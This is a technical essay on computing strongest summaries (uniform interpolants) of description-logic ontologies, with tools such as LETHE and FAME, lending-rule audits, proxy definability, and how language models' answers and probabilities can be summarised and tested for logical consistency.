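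In ALC, a summary exists exactly when the commitments up to a certain nesting depth entail those one level deeper. This test is simple in principle, but for a theory of n symbols Jung and Knorr derive a depth of 2 to the power 2·2ⁿ, plus one. For nine symbols, about as many as the elephant theory has, that is roughly 10³⁰⁸. The procedure behind the 2ExpTime result avoids enumerating commitments to that depth by using automata to search for pairs of interpretations like the two lines of elephants.

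Even when a summary exists, it may be too long to write down. In both languages, its length is at most triple exponential in the length of the theory, of the form 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), and some theories need summaries that long. Lutz and Wolter's lower bound for ALC also implies that an algorithm published in 2010 was incorrect, because it always returned summaries of at most double exponential length.

Nadeschda Nikitina and Sebastian Rudolph proved the lower bound for EL by encoding a binary counter in a theory. Jung and Knorr outline the construction, which a breeders' register can illustrate. Every animal in the British or Irish stud book has generation number 0. If an animal's dam and sire both have generation number k, and k is less than 7, the animal has generation number k + 1. Animals with generation number 7 are purebred.

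The theory stores the generation number as three bits, with one hidden concept for "this bit is 1" and another for "this bit is 0". Each bit changes if all the lower bits are 1 in both parents, and otherwise stays the same. This takes about fifteen short statements to describe.

Hiding the bits leaves the two stud books, the two parent relations and "purebred". Without the bits, the summary cannot count generations, so it has to spell out the pedigree: an animal is purebred if each of its 128 ancestors seven generations back is in one stud book or the other. EL has no "or", so each way of assigning the two books to the 128 positions requires its own statement, for a total of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A fourth bit would extend the pedigree to fifteen generations and 32,768 ancestors, and the number of statements would have nearly ten thousand digits.

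ALC can express "in the British or the Irish book" at each of the 128 positions, so one long statement replaces all of these. With n bits, the length of this statement is double exponential in n. To force a triple exponential in ALC as well, the proof uses a counter with 2ⁿ bits instead of n.

### Settling for less than a finite summary

As Jung and Knorr say, the easiest solution is often to add the troublesome symbol to the vocabulary. If the auditor accepts "mammal", the elephant theory is its own summary. Otherwise she has three options, and each gives up something different.

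She can limit the depth. At depth three, the elephant summary would state that every elephant has a mother who has a mother who has a mother. This is sound, but a reader can't tell whether the theory requires a fourth generation. Limiting the depth is reasonable if the auditor only asks about short chains, such as whether a company's owner has an owner on a sanctions list. Michel Ludwig and Boris Konev's method guarantees which depths the summary preserves, but the summary may need exponentially deeper nesting to do so.

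She can also extend the language with greatest fixpoints, which express an endless pattern in finite form. The elephant summary becomes

A ⊑ νX.∃r.X

The right-hand side stands for the limit of the sequence ⊤, ∃r.⊤, ∃r.∃r.⊤ and so on, so every elephant has a mother, who has a mother, and so on without end. ALC with fixpoints always has a uniform interpolant, so this option keeps every commitment that ALC can express. However, the result is harder to read, and most ontology software can't use it because OWL does not support fixpoints.

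The remaining option replaces the fixpoint with a new symbol, D:

A ⊑ D

D ⊑ ∃r.D

This has the right consequences about elephants and mothers, and OWL can express it. But it violates the vocabulary condition, and here it is just the original theory with "mammal" renamed, so an owner who wanted to keep the concept secret would have hidden only its name. Auxiliary symbols are more useful when a few of them replace many hidden ones. Sakr and Schmidt (2021), in *Semantic Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics*, tested a method of this kind on large ontologies, removing between 10% and 50% of the vocabulary. The more symbols they removed, the fewer auxiliary symbols remained in the results.

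### How LETHE and FAME eliminate a symbol

LETHE is a program for computing these summaries, which Koopmann (2020), in *LETHE*, describes together with a set of tests. It forgets one name at a time, mostly by resolution. Resolution is harder here than in propositional logic because the hidden name may describe a successor instead of the object itself. Jung and Knorr work through a small case in letters, which fits two rules about loans:

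- Every staff loan has a guarantor who is a manager and vetted.
- Any loan with a guarantor who is vetted and lives abroad goes to review.

The auditor wants to hide "vetted". LETHE first breaks the rules into clauses, using helper concepts for whatever they require of guarantors. Here H₁ stands for "manager and vetted", and H₂ for "not both vetted and abroad":

1. Every staff loan has a guarantor who is H₁.
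2. Every H₁ is a manager.
3. Every H₁ is vetted.
4. Every loan goes to review or has only guarantors who are H₂.
5. Every H₂ is not vetted or does not live abroad.

"Vetted" appears in clauses 3 and 5, but resolving them directly would produce a clause that restricts H₁ and H₂ jointly. LETHE forbids such clauses because it can remove the helpers at the end only if each clause restricts at most one of them.

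It therefore combines clauses 1 and 4 first. Every staff loan has a guarantor who is H₁, and unless the loan goes to review, all its guarantors are H₂. So every staff loan either goes to review or has a guarantor who is both H₁ and H₂. LETHE introduces a new helper, H₃, to stand for both. The restrictions on H₁ and H₂ also apply to H₃, so every H₃ is a manager, is vetted, and is either not vetted or not abroad. LETHE can now resolve on "vetted" and derive that every H₃ is not abroad.

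It then discards all clauses that contain "vetted" and replaces the helpers with what is left of their definitions. Two statements remain:

- Every staff loan has a guarantor who is a manager.
- Every staff loan goes to review or has a guarantor who is a manager and does not live abroad.

The second is the kind of commitment an auditor is looking for. It links staff loans to reviews, which neither original rule does alone.

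The same procedure shows how fixpoints arise. In the elephant theory, LETHE introduces a helper H for the mother, with the axioms "every mammal has a mother who is H" and "every H is a mammal". Resolving on "mammal" gives "every elephant has a mother who is H" and "every H has a mother who is H". The definition of H now refers to itself, so LETHE can't remove H simply by substituting its definition. Koopmann's program lets the user choose whether to approximate to a fixed depth or keep the helper.

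LETHE always finds a summary in ALC with fixpoints, but it may return a fixpoint even if a summary without one exists. Jung and Knorr know of no practical method for deciding whether a realistic ontology has a summary without fixpoints.

FAME, a program by Yizheng Zhao and Renate Schmidt, uses a shortcut that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1935. Ackermann's lemma applies when a statement B ⊑ C gives an upper limit for the hidden concept B, C doesn't mention B, and B appears only positively everywhere else, as it does on the right of "every G is a B". The program can then delete B ⊑ C and replace B with C throughout. For example, if N is the hidden concept, replacing N with R reduces G ⊑ N and N ⊑ R to G ⊑ R.

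Getting a theory into this form is the difficult part. FAME may have to rearrange a statement, for example by rewriting "every guarantor of a staff loan is vetted" as "anyone who guarantees a staff loan is vetted". This requires the inverse of the guarantor role, which ALC doesn't have. Sometimes no rearrangement works, and FAME fails to remove the name.

When the lemma does apply, the result is stronger than a uniform interpolant in ALC. It preserves every consequence about the remaining symbols that second-order logic can express, including facts about numbers such as the need for two guarantors. This is called semantic forgetting. Sakr and Schmidt (2022) developed a method to compute the information that ordinary, weaker forgetting loses.

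### Tests on real ontologies

Konev and colleagues ran one of the first large tests with NUI, a program for EL extended with a few features for roles. They used a 2005 version of SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with about 380,000 statements, and an ontology from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) with about 63,000. Neither contains a loop of the elephant kind, so a finite summary exists for every vocabulary. They selected the names in each vocabulary at random and ran NUI on a computer with 3 GB of memory.

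NUI succeeded in 93% of cases for SNOMED CT with 2,000 names in the vocabulary, but in only 59.5% with 5,000. For the NCI ontology, its success rate fell from 97% with 5,000 names to 59.2% with 20,000. In every failed case, it ran out of memory after several hours.

The successful summaries varied widely in size. With 3,000 names from SNOMED CT, almost half were smaller than the corresponding module, a selection of the ontology's own statements that preserves the same commitments but may contain hidden symbols. But ten of the 83 summaries had more than a million symbols, and Konev and colleagues found one more than eleven times as large as SNOMED CT. When they allowed "or" in the summaries, NUI completed every case in these tests within fifteen minutes. The breeders' register shows why that could help so much. However, allowing "or" makes it harder to check whether two summaries are equivalent.

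In *Efficient Computation of General Modules for ALC Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2023), Yang, Koopmann and colleagues compared LETHE and FAME on 222 ontologies from a 2015 competition for reasoning software, after removing statements that ALC can't express. For each ontology they drew 50 vocabularies of 100 names, favouring names that occur often, and allowed 600 seconds per summary. They also tested a hybrid in which their own program, GEMO, does most of the elimination and LETHE removes any helper symbols that remain. The times and lengths below cover only the 78% of cases in which every method in the study succeeded. Length is roughly the number of names in the summary, counting repetitions.

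| | LETHE | FAME | GEMO with LETHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.3% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
| Median time (seconds) | 13.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Median length | 196 | 271 | 162 |
| Average length | 609 | 6,661 | 364 |
| Greatest length | 131,886 | 9,446,325 | 21,891 |

A typical summary of 100 names is short enough to read in one sitting, but a few are far too long to read. The longest statement in a LETHE summary had length 4 in the median case and 26,840 in the worst case, which Yang and colleagues consider beyond human understanding. They therefore recommend general modules, which may use hidden symbols where that makes the result simpler. GEMO's general modules are at most single exponential in size, and it produced them in 97.3% of cases. An auditor who only wants to understand the ontology may prefer general modules, but an owner who needs to keep the hidden symbols secret can't publish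 them safely.

Success rates depend on what counts as success. The project page for *FAME 2.0* reports solutions in nearly 90% of test cases on biomedical ontologies, most of them in under ten seconds. But Koopmann tried that version and could not produce OWL files for most inputs, because its results use constructs that OWL lacks. He used an older version for his comparison, on 198 ontologies with vocabularies of 100 names, and kept partial results when time ran out. He argues that a quick summary with a few extra symbols is often better than a long wait.

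LETHE reached the full vocabulary in most of these cases. It ran out of memory on seven ontologies, and only when Koopmann chose names that were related to one another. Auditors are likely to choose related names too, so tests with random vocabularies may overstate how well the tools will work for them.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *UI-FAME*, applied a stricter standard, counting a run as successful only if it removed every hidden symbol and stayed within ALC, using at most 20 minutes and 8 GB of memory. They tested 494 ontologies from an Oxford collection, none with more than 10,000 statements, and hid a random 10% or 30% of the names. LETHE's success rate was 85.4% on the smallest ontologies with 10% hidden, and 50% on the largest with 30% hidden. UI-FAME, a relative of FAME that combines Ackermann's lemma with resolution, had success rates of 89.7% and 68.6% on the same two tests.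 The lemma was enough to remove a concept name in almost 97% of UI-FAME's elimination rounds.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two programs' summaries, which were logically equivalent in 97.08% of cases. In 2.85% one summary was strictly stronger than the other, and in 0.07% neither entailed the other. Correct summaries are always equivalent, so at least one program must have been wrong in about 3% of cases. Where one summary was stronger, either it contained something the ontology doesn't entail or the weaker one had lost a commitment. An auditor can find out which by checking whether the original ontology entails each statement in the stronger summary.

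## Using summaries to find undeclared commitments

A lender that publishes a leaflet about its lending policy has declared a specification, a set of statements meant to describe its decisions. An auditor can compare the leaflet with the strongest summary of the actual rules, as long as both use the same vocabulary. Suppose the leaflet contains one statement, D → ¬A, which means that the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment. The auditor's vocabulary is G, D and A, and the rules are still G → N, N → R and R → ¬A. D does not appear in any of the rules, so the strongest summary is again G → ¬A.

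The summary does not entail the leaflet, because the rules let the lender approve a non-member of G who has missed a payment. D → ¬A is therefore a missing commitment, which the leaflet promises but the rules do not imply. The leaflet does not entail the summary either, because it is consistent with approving a member of G who has never missed a payment, so G → ¬A is an undeclared commitment.

Only the search for undeclared commitments needs a summary. To find missing commitments, the auditor can check each statement in the leaflet against the original rules. If she checked each rule against the leaflet to find undeclared commitments, she would flag all three rules, since the leaflet entails none of them, but her list would not include G → ¬A.

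If the comparison finds no difference in either direction, the rules and the leaflet are inseparable for the chosen vocabulary, meaning that they entail the same statements in it. Otherwise, they have a logical difference, which is the set of statements in the vocabulary that one entails and the other doesn't. Jung and Knorr note that this set is infinite unless it is empty. The auditor can still report it in finite form by listing the rules in the summary that the leaflet doesn't entail. If there are none, the leaflet entails the whole summary and therefore every commitment the rules make in the vocabulary.

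Comparing two texts is no substitute for comparing what follows from them. Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2014), in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, note that reordering statements changes the text but not what follows from it. They accept that textual and structural comparisons have uses, for instance in showing changes to comments, which have no logical meaning but may matter to the people who maintain a theory.

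The auditor can also use inseparability to check a summary the lender calculated. The summary is correct if it uses only terms from the vocabulary, follows from the rules and is inseparable from them. Jung and Knorr report that this check takes double exponential time in the worst case for ALC. If the language also has inverse roles, names for individuals and "at most one" restrictions, no program can decide every case.

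### Updates that change old commitments

An owner who adds rules about a new concept usually expects everything else to stay the same. If it does, the new theory is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that it contains all the old statements and the two are inseparable for the old vocabulary. Adding a definition of a brand-new name is always conservative, because any interpretation that satisfied the old theory also satisfies the new one once the new name has its defined meaning.

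Partial rules about a new name are riskier. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, start from a theory with three statements:

- Every human eats something.
- Every plant grows in some area.
- Everything vegetarian is healthy.

An update then introduces the concept "food":

- Every human eats some food.
- Every food that is a plant is vegetarian.

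Both additions contain the new word. A human who eats only plants eats some food. That food must be a plant, so it is vegetarian. Every human who eats only plants therefore eats something vegetarian, and so something healthy. Neither conclusion mentions food or follows from the old theory, which doesn't imply that any plant is vegetarian.

The lending rules could have developed in the same way. If the lender already had rules about G, R and A, it might have added G → N and N → R to introduce the list of areas. Both additions contain the new symbol N, but together they entail G → R, which doesn't contain N.

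Whether an update is conservative also depends on the language used for the comparison. EL can't express the "only" in the conclusion about people who eat only plants, and Botoeva and colleagues show that the update is a conservative extension in EL. A reviewer with an EL tool would correctly report that no EL statement about the old concepts had changed, but would miss that conclusion.

### Comparing editions of SNOMED CT

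In *Tracking Logical Difference in Large-Scale Ontologies*, Zhao, Alghamdi and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of comparison to SNOMED CT, a medical terminology. Their program takes two editions and forgets every name that occurs only in the newer one. A separate reasoning program then checks whether the older edition entails each statement in the resulting summary. A statement that it doesn't entail is a witness of a change. Zhao and colleagues call a witness explicit if it is stated in the newer edition and implicit if it is only entailed there.

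| Older and newer edition | New concept names | Witnesses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, January 2017 and July 2017 | 10,696 | 8,496 | 2,110 | 6,386 |
| International, July 2017, and Australian | 102,880 | 42,920 | 42,854 | 66 |
| International, July 2017, and Canadian | 1,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Canadian edition added 1,700 names without changing what could be inferred about the existing ones, so it is a conservative extension. In the January–July comparison, three quarters of the witnesses were implicit, so a search through the new edition's own statements would have missed them. The reverse comparison gave 2,260 witnesses of lost information, which are statements that the January edition supported and the July edition did not. The forgetting step took 69 seconds for the January–July comparison and over an hour for the Australian edition.

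The number of witnesses depends on how the program words the summary, so it is not a good measure of how much changed. In a small example that Zhao and colleagues use to explain their method, "every A is a C" counts as an implicit witness even though it follows from the old statement "every A is a B" and the explicit witness "every B is a C". Some of the 6,386 implicit witnesses may likewise follow from old statements and explicit witnesses. A witness is also not necessarily a mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a medical expert may need to review the Australian changes.

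In *Tracking Semantic Evolutionary Changes in Large-Scale Ontological Knowledge Bases*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) completed twenty comparisons of international editions of SNOMED CT released between 2016 and 2020. The slowest forgetting task removed about 23,400 concept names in 49 minutes. They wrote their summaries in SNOMED CT's own language, EL with a hierarchy of roles. They objected that earlier tools, including Zhao's, used richer languages and could therefore report spurious witnesses. This objection is reasonable from people who maintain a terminology in EL, but an auditor may disagree, because the conclusion about people who eat only plants would count as spurious even though it is a real consequence of the update.

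### Tracing a commitment to the original rules

An implicit witness appears nowhere in the theory, so removing it requires finding the statements that produce it. A module helps with this because it is a subset of the theory's statements that is inseparable from the whole theory for the chosen vocabulary. If a lender has hundreds of rules about pensions, premises and loans, the module for G and A might contain only G → N, N → R and R → ¬A.

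The summary G → ¬A is shorter, but an auditor may prefer the module because it contains the sentences that somebody wrote, approved and can amend. A module is also never longer than the theory, whereas a summary can be vastly longer. Jung and Knorr add that very fast methods can extract modules by looking only at the form of the statements, although these modules may include more than necessary.

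A small module can falsely reassure an auditor, however. Suppose the lender has a second set of rules, under which every member of G falls into a pricing category, P, and the lender approves nobody in P. The original three rules are still a module for G and A, because the second set only adds another way to derive G → ¬A. But if the lender repeals N → R, it still refuses every member of G under the second set. Botoeva and colleagues describe a stricter kind of module, the depleting module, in which the statements left out imply nothing substantive about any symbol in the module. A depleting module that contains the original three rules must also contain the two about P, so the auditor would see both ways to derive the refusal.

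### Proxies that survive deletion

A lender worried about treating G differently may remove group membership from its data. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, is ineffective because other features encode the same information. For example, the name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender.

Logic has an exact version of this problem. Suppose four facts are true of a city:

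- G → N: every member of G lives in a listed area.
- N → (G ∨ H): everyone in a listed area belongs to G or to another group, H.
- H → C: every member of H banks with a certain credit union.
- G → ¬C: no member of G banks there.

The lender's permitted symbols are N and C. Together, the four facts determine G once N and C have values, although none of them defines G. People outside the listed areas don't belong to G, and neither do the credit union's customers. Anyone who lives in a listed area and banks elsewhere can't belong to H, so they must belong to G.

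Logicians say that a theory implicitly defines a symbol in terms of others if any two satisfying interpretations that agree on the others (and on which objects exist) also agree on that symbol. It explicitly defines the symbol if it entails an equivalence such as

G ↔ (N ∧ ¬C)

An explicit definition of a symbol fixes its interpretation. In 1953, Evert Beth proved the harder converse for first-order logic, that if a theory's other symbols fix a symbol, they can be used to define it explicitly. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) proves a version in which the definition is restricted to any chosen selection of those symbols. So if the permitted symbols fix a protected attribute, a first-order formula in those symbols defines it.

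The proof doubles as a method for finding the definition. Write T for the four facts, and make a copy, T′, that has G′ and H′ in place of G and H but keeps N and C. If N and C fix G, then T and T′ together entail G → G′. Rearranging this gives

T ∧ G entails T′ → G′

The two sides share only N and C, so they have a Craig interpolant δ in those symbols. Since T ∧ G entails δ, T entails G → δ. Since δ entails T′ → G′, removing the primes shows that T also entails δ → G. So δ defines G, and in this example δ is N ∧ ¬C.

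To show that no definition exists, it is enough to find two satisfying interpretations that agree on the permitted symbols and differ on the attribute. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) recounts that Beth reached his theorem by reflecting on this test, known as Padoa's method. If we drop the last fact, members of G may bank with the credit union. A customer who lives in a listed area and banks there might then belong to G or only to H, so N and C no longer fix G. They still determine part of G, because everyone in a listed area who banks elsewhere belongs to it.

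Now restore the fourth fact and suppose the lender also has an openly discriminatory rule, G → ¬A. If it forgets G and H, one rule remains:

(N ∧ ¬C) → ¬A

This rule mentions neither group, but as long as the four facts hold, it applies to every member of G and to nobody else. Deleting the question about group membership from the application form would not help either if applicants still have to state where they live and bank.

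Checking whether T and T′ entail G → G′ is more dependable for an auditor than looking for a written definition. Beth's theorem carries over to ALC, but Jung and Knorr report that the version in which the permitted symbols are chosen freely fails when ALC is extended with role hierarchies or names for individuals. In those languages, the permitted symbols can fix an attribute even though no concept built from them defines it. The first-order theorem also fails when only finite interpretations are allowed. Even in ALC, the shortest definition can be double exponentially long, and Jung and Knorr know of no description-logic reasoner that computes interpolants.

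The test finds only perfect proxies. A single member of G with a credit union account is enough to make the fourth fact false. Most proxies in real data are only correlated with the attribute, so finding them takes statistics. The test also shows only that the lender could work out who belongs to G, not that its decisions depend on membership. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) addresses both limits by measuring association statistically and by looking inside the program for uses of proxies, which requires white-box access. It leaves people to judge whether a particular use is discriminatory.

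### Publishing a summary without private symbols

A module that contains private symbols is unsuitable for publication, but the owner can compute and publish the strongest summary for all the other symbols. In *Towards Practical Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting for ALC TBoxes*, Ludwig and Konev (2013) tested this use, which they call "ontology obfuscation", on real ontologies. They concluded that in many practical cases a summary exists and a program can compute it.

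What a summary still reveals is clear from an example of Jung and Knorr's. Every university has enrolled a graduate student and an undergraduate, no graduate student is an undergraduate, and no university is either of these. Suppose the owner wants to hide the concept "graduate student". The summary consists of two statements:

- No university is an undergraduate.
- Every university has enrolled an undergraduate, and has enrolled something that is neither an undergraduate nor a university.

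The summary omits the hidden name, but a reader still learns that universities enrol a second kind of member and will probably guess which. The calculation is correct, because the strongest summary is also the most revealing statement the owner could truthfully derive in that vocabulary. An owner who wants to reveal less can hide more symbols, such as "has enrolled", or publish a weaker summary, but either choice gives the auditor less information.

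Before publishing, the owner can also apply the definability test to each private symbol, using what outsiders are likely to know as the theory. If those facts define the private symbol in terms of the published ones, a reader who knows them can work out what the owner concealed. For example, anyone who knows the four facts about the city can read (N ∧ ¬C) → ¬A as a rule about G.

Summaries can also let two owners check for conflicts without showing each other their rules. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* presents Abraham Robinson's theorem that two first-order theories contradict each other only if one entails some statement in their shared vocabulary and the other entails its negation. So if a lender and an insurer exchange strongest summaries for the symbols they share, any contradiction between their full rule sets will also appear between the summaries.

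### Commitments outside the vocabulary

An auditor can miss a commitment if the vocabulary she chooses lacks the words needed to state it. Suppose the leaflet states R → ¬A (the lender refuses high-risk applicants), and she chooses only R and A. The strongest summary of the lending rules in that vocabulary is also R → ¬A, so she finds no difference. If she adds G, the summary also includes G → R, which the leaflet doesn't entail.

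Botoeva and colleagues define inseparability so that enlarging the vocabulary can make more theories separable but never fewer. A clean result for a large vocabulary therefore also holds for every smaller vocabulary within it, but a clean result for R and A is no evidence about G. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using every name that the two editions of SNOMED CT shared. That works for two versions of the same theory, but a leaflet covers only a few of a lender's concepts, and a summary over the full vocabulary would just repeat the lender's rules. A sensible compromise is to start with the concepts in the leaflet and then repeat the comparison with each sensitive concept added.

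Leaving out a concept loses nothing logically if the remaining symbols define it. In the city with the credit union, an auditor who omits G but keeps N, C and A still gets (N ∧ ¬C) → ¬A, which is equivalent to G → ¬A given the four facts. But she will recognise the equivalence only if she knows the definition of G, so it is worth running the definability test on any sensitive concept she leaves out.

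Adding a concept to the vocabulary has no effect if the theory contains nothing about it, as when a lender's written policy leaves out G → N. The auditor then has to add that background fact from another source, such as a census, before computing the summary. She also has to make sure that "listed area" means the same thing in the census and in the lender's policy.

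## What a neural network can be said to commit to

A lender's written policy consists of statements, so an auditor knows what to draw conclusions from. With a neural network, she must first decide whether to look for its commitments in the function it computes, the answers it tends to give, or the probabilities it assigns. Each choice leads to a different summary, and for some networks only one gives anything usable.

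### Functions, answers and probabilities

The function of the two-input lending network is a table with one row for each of the four kinds of applicant. If the function is what counts, a commitment is a statement that is true in every row, given an agreed meaning for the inputs and the output. The strongest summary is then the projection of the table onto the chosen columns. For N and A, it is A ↔ ¬N, meaning that the lender approves exactly those applicants who live outside the listed areas. For D (a missed payment) and A, all four combinations appear in the table, so the network has no commitment linking missed payments to approval.

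This kind of summary can't be contradictory, because every row is a real case. It is also closed under logic, meaning that whatever follows from the network's commitments is also a commitment. This is because if two statements are true in every row, so is anything they jointly imply.

A language model also computes a function, but one about text rather than loans. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. This function might assign "yes" a probability of at least 0.9 after a certain question. That fact becomes a claim about lending only if the auditor treats the output as an answer.

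Suppose the lender's staff consult a language model, and it answers yes to each of the three lending rules, G → N, N → R and R → ¬A. One summary in G and A lists the statements about G and A that the model affirms when asked. Another is the strongest statement about G and A that follows from all its answers, including those about N and R. This gives G → ¬A, whether or not the model would affirm it. If the model affirms everything that follows from its answers, the two summaries are equivalent. Otherwise they can differ.

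Probabilities allow a more detailed summary. Suppose the model assigns a probability to every combination of G, N, R and A, and only the five combinations that satisfy the rules get more than zero:

| G | N | R | A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | 0.10 |
| false | true | true | false | 0.15 |
| false | false | true | false | 0.20 |
| false | false | false | false | 0.05 |
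| false | false | false | true | 0.50 |

To summarise this in G and A, the auditor adds up the rows that differ only in N and R:

P(G, A) = Σ P(G, N, R, A), summing over the values of N and R

Statisticians call the result the marginal distribution. It assigns probability 0.10 to refused members of G, 0.40 to refused non-members, 0.50 to approved non-members and zero to approved members. Projection keeps a combination if it appears in any possible row, while the marginal distribution also records how probable it is. So the auditor still learns that G → ¬A, and also that, under the model, the lender refuses 44% of non-members.

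### Denying what follows

Suppose the model affirms all three rules, but when the auditor describes an applicant who belongs to G, its answer is that the lender will approve the loan. This answer contradicts what the rules imply about that applicant.

In 1984, the computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced a distinction between explicit beliefs, which a system actively holds to be true, and implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones. The strongest summary of the model's answers describes its implicit beliefs. It shows the auditor what must be true if all the answers are true, but it doesn't predict the model's next answer.

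Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that whoever asserts something becomes accountable for what others can infer from it. For example, someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. In this sense the model is still committed to refusing the applicant, but it is just as accountable for having said the opposite. The auditor can report that the four answers can't all be true and ask the lender which one is wrong. She has to submit real applications to find out what the model would recommend on them, because the four answers don't show this.

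### A hundred statements at 0.99

Even a perfect reasoner shouldn't always accept the conjunction of everything it affirms. David Makinson made this point in 1965 with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain.

Suppose a model holds 100 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is

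0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model is therefore right to affirm each statement but wrong to affirm that all of them are true, since there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. With 459 such statements, that chance passes 99%. A model that affirms every statement to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.99 would then affirm all 459 and also affirm that at least one is false. Those 460 answers cannot all be true, although the probabilities behind them are coherent.

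If the statements aren't independent, the probability that all 100 are true could be anything from 0 to 0.99. The lower limit is 0 because the chances of error, 0.01 for each statement, can add up to 1. For the three lending rules they add up to at most 0.03, so a model that assigns each rule a probability of 0.99 must assign G → ¬A at least 0.97. Conclusions that depend on a few confident answers are therefore fairly safe, but one that depends on a hundred has no guaranteed minimum probability above 0. An auditor should record how many answers each reported commitment depends on.

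### Contradictory answers

A contradiction has much wider effects in classical logic, where it implies every statement. From p we can infer "p or q" for any q, and from that and ¬p we can infer q. No interpretation satisfies a contradictory set of answers, so the table is empty, and it stays empty whichever columns the auditor crosses out. The strongest summary is therefore a contradiction in every vocabulary. If the lender's model gave two conflicting answers about baking temperatures, its classical summary in G and A would imply both that the lender refuses every applicant and that it approves every applicant.

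Researchers who test reasoning also have to decide how to treat contradictory premises. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark that includes such premises, counts "indeterminate" as the correct response to them, while acknowledging that in classical logic they entail any proposition.

One repair, which Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970, uses consistent subsets. The auditor finds every set of answers that is free of contradiction and would become contradictory if she added any of the remaining answers. She keeps only what follows from each of these sets. With the three lending rules and the two conflicting answers about baking, there are two such sets, one for each baking answer. Both contain all three rules, so she keeps G → ¬A.

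The result is different if the conflict concerns G and A, as when the three rules are combined with the answer that this member of G will get the loan. Omitting any one of these four answers leaves a consistent set. If the omitted answer is the one about the applicant, the set implies G → ¬A. If it is one of the rules, the set still contains the answer about the applicant, which contradicts G → ¬A. Nothing informative about G and A therefore follows from every set. This is frustrating but reasonable, because the answers give no reason to prefer one set to another.

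The repair is too cautious for the preface problem. Each of the 459 statements is missing from one of the consistent sets, so the repair keeps none of them. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) raises the same objection to a similar rule called collective defeat, which would leave the author unable to believe anything in her own book. There may also be many sets to check, since ten unrelated pairs of conflicting answers produce 1,024.

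The auditor could instead discard the answers the model is least confident in, if its stated confidence is informative. Or she could use a weaker logic. In Levesque's logic of explicit belief, a system can believe both p and ¬p without believing every other sentence. But the same weakness makes resolution invalid, so she could no longer derive G → ¬A from the three rules.

### Do models accept the consequences of their answers?

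Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short reasoning questions and four rewordings of each, such as a double negation or a contrapositive (which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P"). GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Letting it reason for longer raised the latter figure to 85.4%.

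With more reasoning, the larger GPT-5.4 still scored 86.6%. It got much better at nested negations, but it wrongly replied "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". The best model, o4-mini, reached 96.9%. These scores measure correctness as well as consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to all five versions would fail. Many questions also supply premises, so they test reasoning more than the model's own views.

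Arkoudas and Batzoglou came closer to testing a model against itself. They asked nine leading models to write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, and then asked each model separately whether individual steps in its proofs were valid. About 20% of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicted with its own judgements, the lowest share of the nine, compared with about 54% for GPT-5. These shares come from undoing a logarithm that the paper's consistency index applies to the share of conflicting proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead interpret the index itself as the probability that a proof agrees with the model's judgements, which would put GPT-5.2's share of conflicting proofs at nearly 40%.

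When a model's direct answer conflicts with what follows from its other answers, neither is reliably more accurate. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares models' direct ratings of bias in clinical trials with ratings derived by applying expert rules to the same models' answers to more detailed questions. On whether a trial departed from its planned treatments, the rules corrected 196 of GPT-5.1's wrong direct ratings and replaced 91 correct ones with wrong ones. On selective reporting of results, they corrected 11 and made 384 wrong. An auditor who inferred the model's judgement on selective reporting from its detailed answers would often have attributed to it a worse judgement than the one it gave directly.

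Stated probabilities have a similar problem, because they may not fit any joint distribution. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. In one of the worse cases, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the first two add up to 0.7833. No distribution fits all three numbers, so there is no marginal distribution to report.

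Bruno de Finetti proved that someone betting against a set of stated probabilities can guarantee a profit exactly when no distribution fits them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which equals the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities fit a distribution. In the example it is 0.011, and moving each of the three probabilities by that much makes them add up. Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. An auditor could repair gpt-oss-120b's probabilities and compute a marginal distribution with little distortion, but repairing Mistral Small 3.2's could move a probability by 20 percentage points. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

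The probability an auditor gets from a model also depends on the method used. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied, and the other asked whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token, the sum missed 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model in effect answered no to both questions. When they asked the model to write its probabilities down, the average error was 0.122. A report of the probability a model assigns to a statement is incomplete unless it specifies how that probability was obtained.

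### How deeply models believe implanted facts

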